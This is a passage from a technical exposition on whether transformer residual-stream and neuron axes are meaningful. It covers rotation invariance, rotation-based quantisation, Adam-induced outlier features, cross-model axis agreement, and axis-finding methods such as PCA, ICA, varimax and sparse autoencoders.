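A small circuit can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues examined the neurons in a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, using descriptions that another language model had written. At the subject noun, the most important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and related to whether the noun was plural. At the last word before the verb, they were in the final layers and related to the form of the verb. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 is high for plural nouns in several languages. Others have less tidy patterns:

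- **Neuron 12056 in layer 19** is strongly negative for plural subjects in English. Its positive values seem to occur, less cleanly, for plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.
- **Neuron 11158 in layer 30** is positive for the English word "it" and negative for an assortment of Russian nouns and pronouns.

These neurons are useful for agreement, but neither responds to only one thing.

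Arora and colleagues also studied questions that take two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An automatic search in the chat version of the model found 257 neurons that were important for this question. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the values of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

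The interventions are good evidence that the labels describe something the model uses. They can't show that neurons are easier to label than other directions, because nobody steered or labelled random directions for comparison. The 23 neurons were also the clearest of the 257, so they are weak evidence about a typical neuron in the circuit. For each neuron, a language model proposed 20 descriptions, a second model tried to predict the neuron's values from each one, and the most predictive description became the label. Researchers could make the missing comparison by putting random directions in the same layer through this procedure and checking whether the best descriptions predict those directions' values as well as the neurons' labels predict theirs.

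## The transformer's residual stream and attention heads

MLP neurons have special axes because of their activation function, but no activation function acts on the residual stream. If the stream's axes are special, something else must be the cause. Very little in the architecture could make them special, because the stream of a trained transformer can be rotated without changing the model's predictions.

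### Turning every writer and counter-turning every reader

Let x be the stream's vector for one token, and let Q be any orthogonal matrix of the same width. We want a copy of the model whose stream is always Qx. This takes three changes:

- Multiply every vector in the embedding table by Q, so that each token starts at Qx.
- Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ. These are the query, key and value matrices, the first matrix of each MLP, and the final matrix that scores the next token.
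- Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with QW, and any bias b added there with Qb.

A reader in the copy computes WQᵀQx = Wx, the same numbers as in the original, so the rest of the layer's computation, including softmax and activation functions, is also the same. If the original layer adds y to the stream, the copy's layer adds Qy. Since Qx + Qy = Q(x + y), the copy's stream is still the original rotated by Q, and the same argument applies to the next layer. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* and call the property computational invariance.

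All the layers must use the same Q because their outputs are added to the same residual stream, and vectors can be meaningfully added only if they use the same axes. Giving each block its own rotation requires an extra matrix on the skip connection around it.

### What normalisation allows

The normalisation before each layer could still get in the way. RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, computes

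RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

where g is a list of learned factors, or gains, one for each coordinate. The square root depends only on the length of x, so it is the same for x and Qx, and the division commutes with rotation. The gains do not. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), and turning that by 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (0.71, 2.12). Turning first gives (0, 1.41), which the gains leave alone.

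Folding the gains into the next matrix solves this problem. Applying W to g ⊙ x̂ gives the same result as applying W diag(g) to x̂, where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix with the gains on its diagonal. After folding, every gain is 1 and RMSNorm commutes with every rotation, so the finished model has an exactly equivalent rotated copy. During training, however, each coordinate has its own gain, so the gains could still help make the axes special.

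Normalisation also limits which linear maps can be applied to the residual stream and compensated for elsewhere. Apart from an overall change of scale, only orthogonal maps qualify, because any other map changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and no fixed matrix can correct for that. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2023 that any full-rank linear map could be compensated for, which is true only without normalisation.

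LayerNorm subtracts the average of x's coordinates, which removes the part of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√d, so it commutes only with rotations that keep this direction on the same line. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) identifies these as the rotations of the remaining d − 1 dimensions. At a width of 4,096, this restriction removes only 4,095 of a rotation's 8.4 million free parameters.

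Even that loss disappears if the subtraction is moved out of LayerNorm. Subtracting the average is a linear operation, so one can build it into the embedding table and every matrix that writes to the stream. The stream's average is then always zero, so LayerNorm has nothing to subtract and becomes RMSNorm. This loses nothing, because LayerNorm would have removed the average before any component read the stream. Ashkboos and colleagues convert models this way before rotating them, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same conversion.

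LayerNorm singles out the all-ones direction, which makes the same angle with every axis, with a cosine of 1/√d. This gives no reason to think that coordinate 17 differs from a mixture of coordinates perpendicular to the all-ones direction.

### Queries, keys and values

The choice of coordinates is even freer inside an attention head. A score is the dot product of a query W_Q x and a key W_K x′. Replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K leaves every score unchanged for any invertible matrix A. The head then takes a weighted sum of the value vectors W_V x and multiplies it by the output matrix W_O, so replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible matrix B.

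Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite an earlier theorem that two attention layers computing the same function can differ only by these two kinds of exchange and by the order of the heads. The theorem excludes some special weights, but randomly drawn weights have zero probability of being among them. In many recent models, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* points out that all the heads in such a group must then share one rotation.

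Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the cosine between two queries depends on the choice of weights, because replacing W_Q with AW_Q, with a compensating change to W_K, can change that cosine without changing the model's function. This replacement doesn't affect cosines in the residual stream.

Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, removes most of the freedom for queries and keys. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair in its own plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every pair turns at its own speed. The score between tokens at positions m and n becomes

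qᵀR k

where R turns each pair by an angle proportional to m − n. The matrix A now has to pass through R for every distance between tokens.

Each pair of coordinates can be treated as one complex number, which RoPE multiplies by e^(iθ), where θ is the angle. Multiplication of complex numbers commutes, so A may rotate and rescale each pair by any amounts, provided the key makes the inverse change of scale. A may not mix two pairs, because they rotate at different speeds. It also may not reflect a pair, because the reflected pair would rotate the wrong way. *FPTQuant* (2025) notes in its proof that reflections do not commute with rotations. Tran and colleagues prove that RoPE leaves only these changes and the freedom in the values, which it does not restrict.

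Some models also normalise the queries and keys before applying RoPE. According to *WUSH-KV* (2026), if the learned gains of that step stay fixed and have no special pattern, A can only flip the sign of whole pairs. For a stream of width 4,096 and heads of width 128, the freedom is as follows:

| Vector | What the neighbouring weights can absorb | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any orthogonal matrix, the same for all layers | 8,386,560 |
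| Values | Any invertible matrix | 16,384 per head or group |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix | 16,384 per head or group |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | A turn and a rescaling of each pair | 128 per head or group |
| Queries and keys with RoPE and normalisation | Sign flips of pairs | None |

With RoPE, a single query coordinate is therefore still arbitrary, but the plane it shares with its partner is not. If coordinates 17 and 18 form a pair, it makes sense to ask what the head uses that pair for, which rotates at its own speed, but not what coordinate 17 means by itself.

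### Rotated models in use

Engineers routinely rotate language models to reduce the compute they need. *SliceGPT* rotates the residual stream so that its axes become the principal components, then deletes the axes along which the stream varies least. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B this way, and the model kept 99 per cent of its performance on zero-shot tasks.

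Rotation is now used mainly for quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 values. Suppose a vector of width 4,096 has one coordinate of 60 and the rest are mostly around 1 in magnitude. If the available values are whole multiples of a step, from −7 to 7, the step must be about 8.6 to reach 60, and every coordinate smaller than 4.3 in magnitude rounds to zero. A rotation can spread the 60 over all the coordinates, adding or subtracting about 60/√4,096 ≈ 0.94 in each. The largest coordinate is then around 5 and the step about 0.7, which preserves much more of the vector.

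*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses randomised Hadamard matrices for the rotation. Before scaling, every entry in these matrices is 1 or −1, so they spread a single large coordinate evenly across all coordinates. With 4 bits for the weights, the activations and the stored keys and values, Llama 2 70B kept 99 per cent of its performance on the same sort of task. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 0.47.

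The places where this method needs extra computation match the table above. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the rotation of the stream into the weights, which adds no computation when the model runs, and do the same for the value vectors within each head. RoPE prevents them from folding a full rotation into the query and key matrices, so the running model has to rotate queries and keys after RoPE. The activation function inside the MLP also prevents folding, so the model must rotate the neurons' outputs just before the last matrix. *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns rotations for the value vectors but leaves queries and keys alone, because RoPE permits too few rotations to suppress large values.

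Later methods choose the rotation more carefully. *SpinQuant* (2024) learns it by gradient descent. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations, GPTQ, a common quantisation method that doesn't rotate, gave a perplexity of about 2 million. *SpinQuant* reached 7.3 with only the rotations that fold into the weights, and 3.8 after adding rotations that the model applies at run time. *ConQuR* (2026) also learns rotations and merges them into the weights. *Output-Aware Rotation for INT2 KV-Cache Quantization* (2026) quantises stored keys and values to 2 bits, and rotates queries and keys so that the rotation cancels in their dot product. *Activation Denoising* (2026) uses the random rotation from *QuaRot* as its default first step.

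These methods show in practice that the finished model doesn't need its native axes. Their benefit comes from something that training has put along particular coordinates. If the axes were randomly oriented, the stream's values would already be evenly spread, and another random rotation would gain nothing.

*DFRot* (2024) finds that Hadamard matrices work much better than ordinary random rotations in 4-bit quantization. The difference vanishes if a few rare tokens with enormous values are kept at 16 bits, which suggests that these tokens cause it. If one coordinate dominates a token's vector, a Hadamard matrix turns it into coordinates of equal size, whereas an ordinary random rotation leaves some several times larger than others. The MLP also has extreme values. *SmoothRot* (2025) reports values above 1,000 at the input to the last MLP matrix and handles them by rescaling the neurons as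 well as rotating them.

### Huge values in a few fixed coordinates

Tim Dettmers drew attention to the outlier coordinates of large transformers before researchers began using rotation to remedy them. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues asked why such extreme values lie along the axes.

In a trained model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of width 1,280, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, and the count grew in later layers. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its value ever went above 6 or below −6 across 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The kurtosis of the stream, which should be about 3 if the axes are arbitrary, was far higher. After a random rotation of the same vectors, it was almost exactly 3.

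LayerNorm seemed the most likely cause of the heavy tails, because it is the only operation in the model's forward computation that treats the stream's axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that subtracts no average and has one gain for the whole vector instead of one per coordinate. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its tails were, if anything, heavier. The heavy tails therefore require neither the averaging nor the separate gains.

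The next suspect was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a very small number to a very large one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. With the modified normalisation, the model should have been exactly free to rotate. The rotated copy described earlier, whose loss barely changed, confirmed that rounding errors don't spoil this in a finished model. They might still matter during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

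| Model | Rotations between the stream and the layers | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis where layers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rotation | The same one everywhere | About 3 | About as high as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | A different one for every read and write | About 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

Both models learned as well as the ordinary one. In the shared-rotation model, the layers compute along one set of axes, while the computer stores the stream and adds to it along another. Apart from rounding, training should proceed exactly as it would without the rotation. The outliers appeared along the axes of the layers' weights. If they existed to protect the additions from rounding errors, they should have appeared along the axes where the additions take place, so this result is strong evidence against the precision hypothesis.

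In the model with independent rotations, each layer's weights have their own axes, and the outliers almost disappear. Elhage and colleagues describe the layers of an ordinary model as "colluding" to establish outliers. One layer can favour an axis slightly, but a large effect requires many layers to favour the same axis.

After ruling out other explanations, the researchers suspected Adam, the optimiser they used. They did not claim this was settled, and they did not train a model with another optimiser.

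### How Adam depends on the axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then moves the weight by the learning rate times

m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting the averages at zero, m is the gradient g and v is g². The ratio is then almost exactly 1 or −1, whatever the size of the gradient. Later steps are less extreme, but a weight whose gradient is steady still moves by about the full learning rate.

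Take two weights with gradient (3, 1), and compare a step along the native axes with a step along axes turned by 45 degrees:

| Axes | Gradient | Adam's first step | The same step on the native axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Turned by 45 degrees | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The gradient points 18 degrees away from the first axis. Adam's step points 45 degrees away from that axis in one case and straight along it in the other, while gradient descent's step would be proportional to (3, 1) in both. (These steps are written with the gradient's sign, and the optimiser subtracts them.) The symmetry argument for a random orientation therefore holds for gradient descent but fails for Adam.

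In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. The excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) climbed above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout with gradient descent. The gradient descent model reached the same loss, though it took about 16 times as many steps, so too little training can't explain its lack of outliers.

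Caples and Neuhaus consider the question settled. The evidence is strong for outliers in a model of this kind, but weaker for axes in general, since features can lie along the axes without raising the kurtosis. They also do not explain exactly how Adam's separate steps for each coordinate produce a few enormous coordinates.

Two other studies modified Adam instead of replacing it. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing the running averages, so that Adam's special axes no longer coincide with those of the weights. With this change, outliers effectively disappeared. This is a closer comparison than replacing Adam with gradient descent, because the optimiser still adapts its steps and only the axes differ.

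*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that a lower learning rate or a larger ε slows the growth of kurtosis. The effect of ε fits the same explanation, because when ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number, so its step becomes proportional to m, as in gradient descent with momentum. SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam along axes computed from the gradients, also slowed the growth.

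### Muon and rotation

Muon, a newer optimiser, adapts its steps without favouring the axes. It treats the gradients of a whole weight matrix together. If the running average of the gradient has singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon's step is approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the singular vectors but sets all the singular values to 1. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) contrasts this with Adam, which rescales each entry of the matrix separately.

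Rotating the stream by Q changes a matrix W that writes to it into QW and rotates W's gradients in the same way, so M becomes QM = (QU)ΣVᵀ. Muon's step is then QUVᵀ, the original step rotated by Q. The same reasoning applies to a matrix that reads from the stream, except that the rotation acts on its other side. *Muon-C* (2026) proves the general statement for rows and columns. If the gradient (3, 1) were a matrix with a single column, the step would be (0.95, 0.32) whichever axes one used to compute it.

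*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with Muon, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of it. Their residual streams may still have special axes, because developers typically keep Adam for weights such as embeddings and biases. The embedding table writes directly to the stream, so training it with Adam can still favour the stream's axes. The independent-rotations experiment suggests that a single source would have a weak effect.

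The evidence on outliers under Muon comes from fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared activation kurtosis on eight benchmarks after fine-tuning with Muon and with Adam. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and practically equal on the other two. But fine-tuning starts from a model that already has outliers, and there is no reason to expect Muon to remove them. A fair test would train the same model from scratch with each optimiser, and the Muon run would also use Muon or another rotation-respecting method for the embeddings.

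### How far the axes agree between language models

Outliers show that the axes are special, but not that the coordinates mean anything or recur in other models. De Varda and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with the rotation test, which compares the native axes with random rotations and with the best rotation a search can find. They used 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba. Mamba is not a transformer, so anything it shares with the others can't be due to attention. They took all the vectors from the residual stream after each block.

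They first matched the coordinates of Pythia-160M with those of each of the other models, using 627 sentences. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference before rounding was 0.021 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all 12 pairs. One pair consisted of two Pythia-160M models that differed only in their random seed. Their coordinates matched better, with an average correlation of 0.30, but rotation reduced the correlation by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

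The preference for native axes is real but very small. More than nine-tenths of the matching score remains after a random rotation, and that part comes from the shared geometry and the number of coordinates available to choose from, not from the axes.

Next they compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, in two experiments. For each voxel in the brain's language areas, they found the best-matching coordinate. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and every model's correlation fell in both. These correlations are small partly because the scans are noisy. The figures come from the most reliable voxels, but even there, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only about 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second.

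The third comparison was with linguistic features:

| Feature | Native minus random | Models in which native was better | Score after the best shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences, 12 types | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct categories ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings of how strongly words evoke each sense | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
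| Ratings of words' emotional tone | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The native axes did better than random ones for every kind of feature, but the best rotation did far better than both. A single rotation worked about as well for all the features as a separate one for each. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

The high values in the last column are less surprising than they look, because a rotation can point an axis in any direction. For one feature, the search is effectively for a good linear probe. These features have only 23 target values between them, and each model has hundreds of coordinates, so there is room to give nearly every target an axis. The gap shows that most of what a model encodes about these features lies along directions that are not axes. It doesn't show that the network could have worked equally well with those directions as its coordinates.

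The brain data give a stricter comparison, because there are many more voxels than features. Across all voxels in the language areas, random, native and best axes scored 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. In both experiments, the native axes scored about a third of the way from random to best.

De Varda and colleagues also measured how widely each feature is spread across coordinates. They fitted a linear readout for each feature and calculated the kurtosis of its weights. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in a few coordinates on the native axes than after random rotations. They had standardised the coordinates beforehand, so this is not simply another effect of the outliers' size.

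The preference develops during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 saved checkpoints, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At the start, the native axes' advantage averaged 0.003, which could be chance. After 143,000 steps it was between 0.009 and 0.017, with most of the rise after step 30,000. In the four larger sizes, the advantage grew even though the matching score itself peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered.

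Adam can explain why the axes are special, but not why different models should represent similar things along them. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the MLPs may explain this similarity. If a few neurons supply most of a coordinate's input, the coordinate will respond much as they do, and there are separate reasons to expect MLP neurons to recur between models. Adam might encourage such concentrated connections, since it scales the step for each output weight separately. Nobody has tested this explanation yet. Researchers could check whether the coordinates that recur are those fed by recurring neurons, or repeat the comparison on models trained with plain gradient descent.

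### A near-random rotation between training runs

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the residual streams of separately trained transformers differ by "an essentially uniform random rotation". McCann studied nine Pythia-70m models, which had streams of width 512 and differed in their random seeds, and a toy model that checks nested brackets.

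At every site from the third of the six blocks onward, a sparse autoencoder trained on one Pythia model reconstructed another model's vectors less accurately than using their average would have. McCann then fitted one rotation R between the two models by the Procrustes method and applied it before the autoencoder, which then explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The models have similar geometry along different axes, as the theory of the Gram matrix allows.

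The claim that R is uniformly random rests mainly on two statistics. One is its distance from the identity matrix, the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. For a random rotation this should be about √(2d), or 32.00, and McCann measured an average of 31.99. But for any orthogonal R,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2(R₁₁ + R₂₂ + … + R_dd)

so the distance depends only on the diagonal entries. Suppose that two models had identical axes in a different order. R would then be a permutation matrix, with a 1 on the diagonal only where a coordinate happened to keep its number. A random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average, which gives a distance of √1022, or 31.97. The statistic can't distinguish perfectly matching axes from completely unrelated ones.

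The other statistic compares the eigenvalues of R, which give the angles by which it rotates different planes, with those of random rotations. McCann found no detectable difference, but this test, too, would miss a permutation. Each cycle of a permutation contributes eigenvalues evenly spaced around the unit circle, and a random permutation of 512 coordinates has only about seven cycles. Its distribution of angles therefore differs from an even spread by at most about 0.014, while a test on 512 eigenvalues needs a difference of roughly 0.06 to reach significance.

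The third figure McCann reports, a distance of 29.6 from R to the nearest permutation, does bear on the question. The distance would be 0 if the axes matched exactly apart from their order. A distance of 29.6 means that, under the best pairing, the axes of two models have an average cosine of only about 0.14, close to what the best pairing would give for a random rotation. This rules out strong agreement between the axes. The measure is much less sensitive to weak agreement, particularly because R gives equal weight to every direction, including those along which the vectors hardly vary and the data provide little evidence about the correct match.

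One of McCann's results doesn't fit the idea that the streams differ by a random rotation. The autoencoders for different seeds had learned dictionaries whose directions matched with an average cosine above 0.9 before any rotation. With a random rotation between the streams, the best match among 4,096 directions should have a cosine of only about 0.16. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same weights and many of their directions hardly moved. The models also differ by more than a rotation. After rotation, the strength with which an autoencoder's features responded to the same text had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between models, up from under 0.08.

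Within a single training run, the axes are much more stable. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia model, the distance from the identity was 16.81 in the one layer that McCann tested, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between each coordinate's old and new axes. A label that fitted a coordinate early in training might still roughly fit it at the end, but would probably not fit the same coordinate in another run.

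The two studies overlap because both include the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, one of five sizes that de Varda and colleagues followed through training. Their test compares matched coordinates with a rotated control, so a reordering of the axes can't distort the result. They found an advantage of at most 0.017 for the native axes at any size, which is small enough that McCann's statistics might not detect it.

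## Choosing axes from the statistics of the data

Where a network's native axes are arbitrary, or barely better than random ones, an analyst can compute other axes from the data. The Gram matrix leaves the orientation of the points open, but it fixes the shape of the cloud they form, and that shape can supply axes. If the first axis follows the longest side of the cloud, it turns whenever the cloud turns, so every rotated copy of the embedding gets the same first coordinate, apart from its sign. The analyst still has to assume which aspect of the shape matters:

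| Method | Assumption | What remains free if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Important directions are perpendicular and differ in variance | Signs |
| Varimax | Coordinates are independent and heavy-tailed | Order and signs |
| Independent component analysis | Coordinates are independent and at most one is Gaussian | Order, signs and scales |
| Sparse autoencoders | Each vector is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary | At best only the order, in practice often the directions too |
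| Full Matryoshka training | The first m coordinates should be useful alone, for every m | Signs and scales, in the linear case with distinct variances |

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) puts the first axis in the direction along which the data vary most. Each later axis follows the greatest remaining variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. If the variances along two axes are equal, the directions of those axes within the plane they span are arbitrary, as with equal eigenvalues of a Gram matrix.

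High variance is also an unreliable sign of importance. In a residual stream with a few outlier coordinates, the leading principal components will mostly align with those coordinates, even if later layers depend on them very little.

PCA cannot distinguish features that have equal variance, and whitening the data gives all features equal variance. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Whitened data stays white under any rotation, so its variances and correlations give no further information about the axes. Any remaining information must be in the shapes of the distributions.

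### Independent and non-Gaussian coordinates

Take two independent features, s₁ and s₂, with mean 0, variance 1 and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Each has a kurtosis of 6. (Kurtosis here describes one coordinate across many inputs, not the coordinates of one token as in the test on the residual stream.) An axis at 45 degrees to both gives the coordinate

y = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

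Its variance is also 1, so its kurtosis is the average of y⁴. Multiplying out, and dropping the terms that average to zero, gives

(6 + 6 × 1 + 6)/4 = 4.5

The middle term comes from 6s₁²s₂². For an axis at angle θ from the first feature, the kurtosis is 3 + 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which falls from 6 at 0 degrees to 5.4 at 20 degrees and 4.5 at 45 degrees. It rises again to 6 at 90 degrees, where the axis lines up with the second feature. The original axes are therefore the two with the highest kurtosis, so an analyst who sees only a rotated copy of the data can find them.

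The coordinates on the diagonal axes are uncorrelated but not independent. An extreme value on one makes an extreme value on the other more likely, and the average of y₁²y₂² is 2.5, whereas independent coordinates would give 1.

None of this works if two features are Gaussian. If they are independent and have equal variance, their joint density depends only on s₁² + s₂², so it looks the same in every direction in their plane. The data have a kurtosis of 3 along every axis in that plane, and the coordinates along any two perpendicular axes are independent, so neither property can identify the original axes. A single Gaussian feature is not a problem, because once the other features have their axes, only one perpendicular direction is left for it.

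*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) set out the general method, which finds the linear map that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. According to *Nonindependent components analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2024), a central result of that work is that the map is unique up to the order and signs of the coordinates if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian. This assumes each source's scale is known, because doubling a source has the same effect on the data as doubling its weight. The result holds for sources mixed by any invertible matrix, not only a rotation. In practice, independent component analysis (ICA) usually whitens the data, which undoes all of the mixing except a rotation, then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian.

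Varimax is older. Psychologists have used it since 1958 to choose among the equally good rotations of a factor model. On whitened data, it maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all the coordinates, which amounts to maximising their total kurtosis. Suppose the true coordinates are independent and that coordinate j has a kurtosis of 3 + κⱼ. After a rotation Q, the kurtosis values exceed 3 by a total of

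Σⱼ κⱼ(Q₁ⱼ⁴ + Q₂ⱼ⁴ + …)

The squares of the entries in each column of Q add up to 1, so the fourth powers add up to at most 1, and they reach 1 only if the column has a single non-zero entry. If every κⱼ is positive, only the true axes therefore give the maximum, in any order and with any signs. Without this condition, varimax can choose the wrong axes. For example, a uniform variable has a kurtosis of only 1.8, and mixing two of them at 45 degrees raises it to 2.4, so varimax would choose the diagonals.

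Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, prove that varimax recovers independent heavy-tailed factors and extend the result to large, noisy tables of data. They use it to reconcile two textbook claims, that rotating the factors cannot improve the fit and that it often makes them easier to interpret. The proof that all rotations fit equally well assumes Gaussian factors, and Maxwell showed in 1860 that Gaussians are the only independent variables whose joint distribution every rotation leaves unchanged.

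Rohe and Zeng also connect heavy tails with sparsity. Any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. A feature that appears in one input out of 100, always at the same strength, has a kurtosis of 98. If features are as sparse as the theory of superposition supposes, they are very far from Gaussian.

Rohe and Zeng recorded which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Scatter plots of the leading principal components showed streaks running out from the centre at an angle to the axes. Varimax rotated eight components so that the streaks lay along the axes. Decades earlier, Thurstone had recommended looking for such streaks and warned that a round cloud "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) shows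 when varimax succeeds and when it fails in harder cases, with many factors or a kurtosis barely above 3.

Both methods assume independence, but the features of a text are rarely independent. For example, a passage about ships is more likely than most to mention the sea. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) studies the dependence that remains between the supposedly independent components of word embeddings. Mesters and Zwiernik find weaker conditions than independence that still identify the axes, but *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that under one such condition, non-Gaussian sources are not enough to identify them.

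### Independent components of word embeddings

ICA has nevertheless worked well on word embeddings. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) trained 512-coordinate word2vec embeddings on a large collection of mostly news text and used an intruder test to compare different axes. In this test, a person sees the four words that lie furthest out in one direction along an axis, plus a fifth word from elsewhere. If the four words share a meaning, the intruder should be easy to spot. Someone guessing at random would find it 20 per cent of the time.

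| Axes | Three human annotators | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| Principal components | Not tested | 27% | Not tested |
| Independent components | 42% | 46% | 51% |

A score near 100 per cent is not possible, because the test covers both directions of every axis and most components have a meaning in only one direction. There was no randomly rotated control, but the native axes are a reasonable substitute because the word2vec loss depends on the vectors only through dot products and the standard program trains them by plain gradient descent.

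The components varied in quality. On about 70 per cent of them, the words with large values lay mostly on one side. Musil and Mareček suspect that most of the rest contain only noise. ICA returns as many components as the user requests, and if some dimensions hold only Gaussian noise, the axes there are arbitrary. The search also starts from a random point, and in two runs on the same embeddings, a large proportion of the components, but not all, had one clear match in the other run. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) deals with this by clustering the components from several runs and labelling the one at the centre of each cluster.

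Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, asked whether different embeddings have the same independent components. They took separately trained embeddings of seven languages, with 300 coordinates each, ran ICA on each language separately, and then used translations to pair the axes. Many axes had a clear counterpart in the other languages, including axes for first names, plants, meals, and ships and the sea. Principal components matched much less well. An English word typically had large values on only a few axes. For example, "ferrari" had large values on an axis for cars and another for Italian things.

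They also tried to translate English words into five other languages by finding the nearest vector, before and after multiplying each language's embeddings by its own random matrix, which rotated and stretched them. With ICA, the first choice was right 19 per cent of the time both times. Accuracy with Procrustes fitting fell from 85 to 19 per cent, because a rotation can't undo a stretch. Accuracy with principal components stayed below 1 per cent. ICA translated poorly, but its axes clearly don't come from the native coordinates, which the random matrices had destroyed.

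### Sparse autoencoders

PCA, varimax and ICA in its usual form return at most as many axes as the space has dimensions. If a plane has five features at the corners of a pentagon, they would return only two axes. In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) work out exactly when the directions of independent sources are still unique if there are more sources than coordinates. For language models, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, which rely on sparsity instead of independence.

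A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of D directions, d₁ to d_D, each of length 1. It turns a vector x into D activations and rebuilds x from them:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = z₁d₁ + … + z_D d_D + c

Training adjusts the dictionary, W, b and c to minimise

|x − x′|² + λ(z₁ + … + z_D)

The second term is an L1 penalty on the activations, which favors using few directions at once. The directions must have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. A common variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

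The penalty selects the directions. Suppose the network has two features, and every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A dictionary with those two directions rebuilds each input from one activation of 1. A dictionary of diagonals, (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), also rebuilds both inputs perfectly, but uses two activations of 0.71 each time. This raises the penalty from λ to 1.41λ, so training favours the first dictionary.

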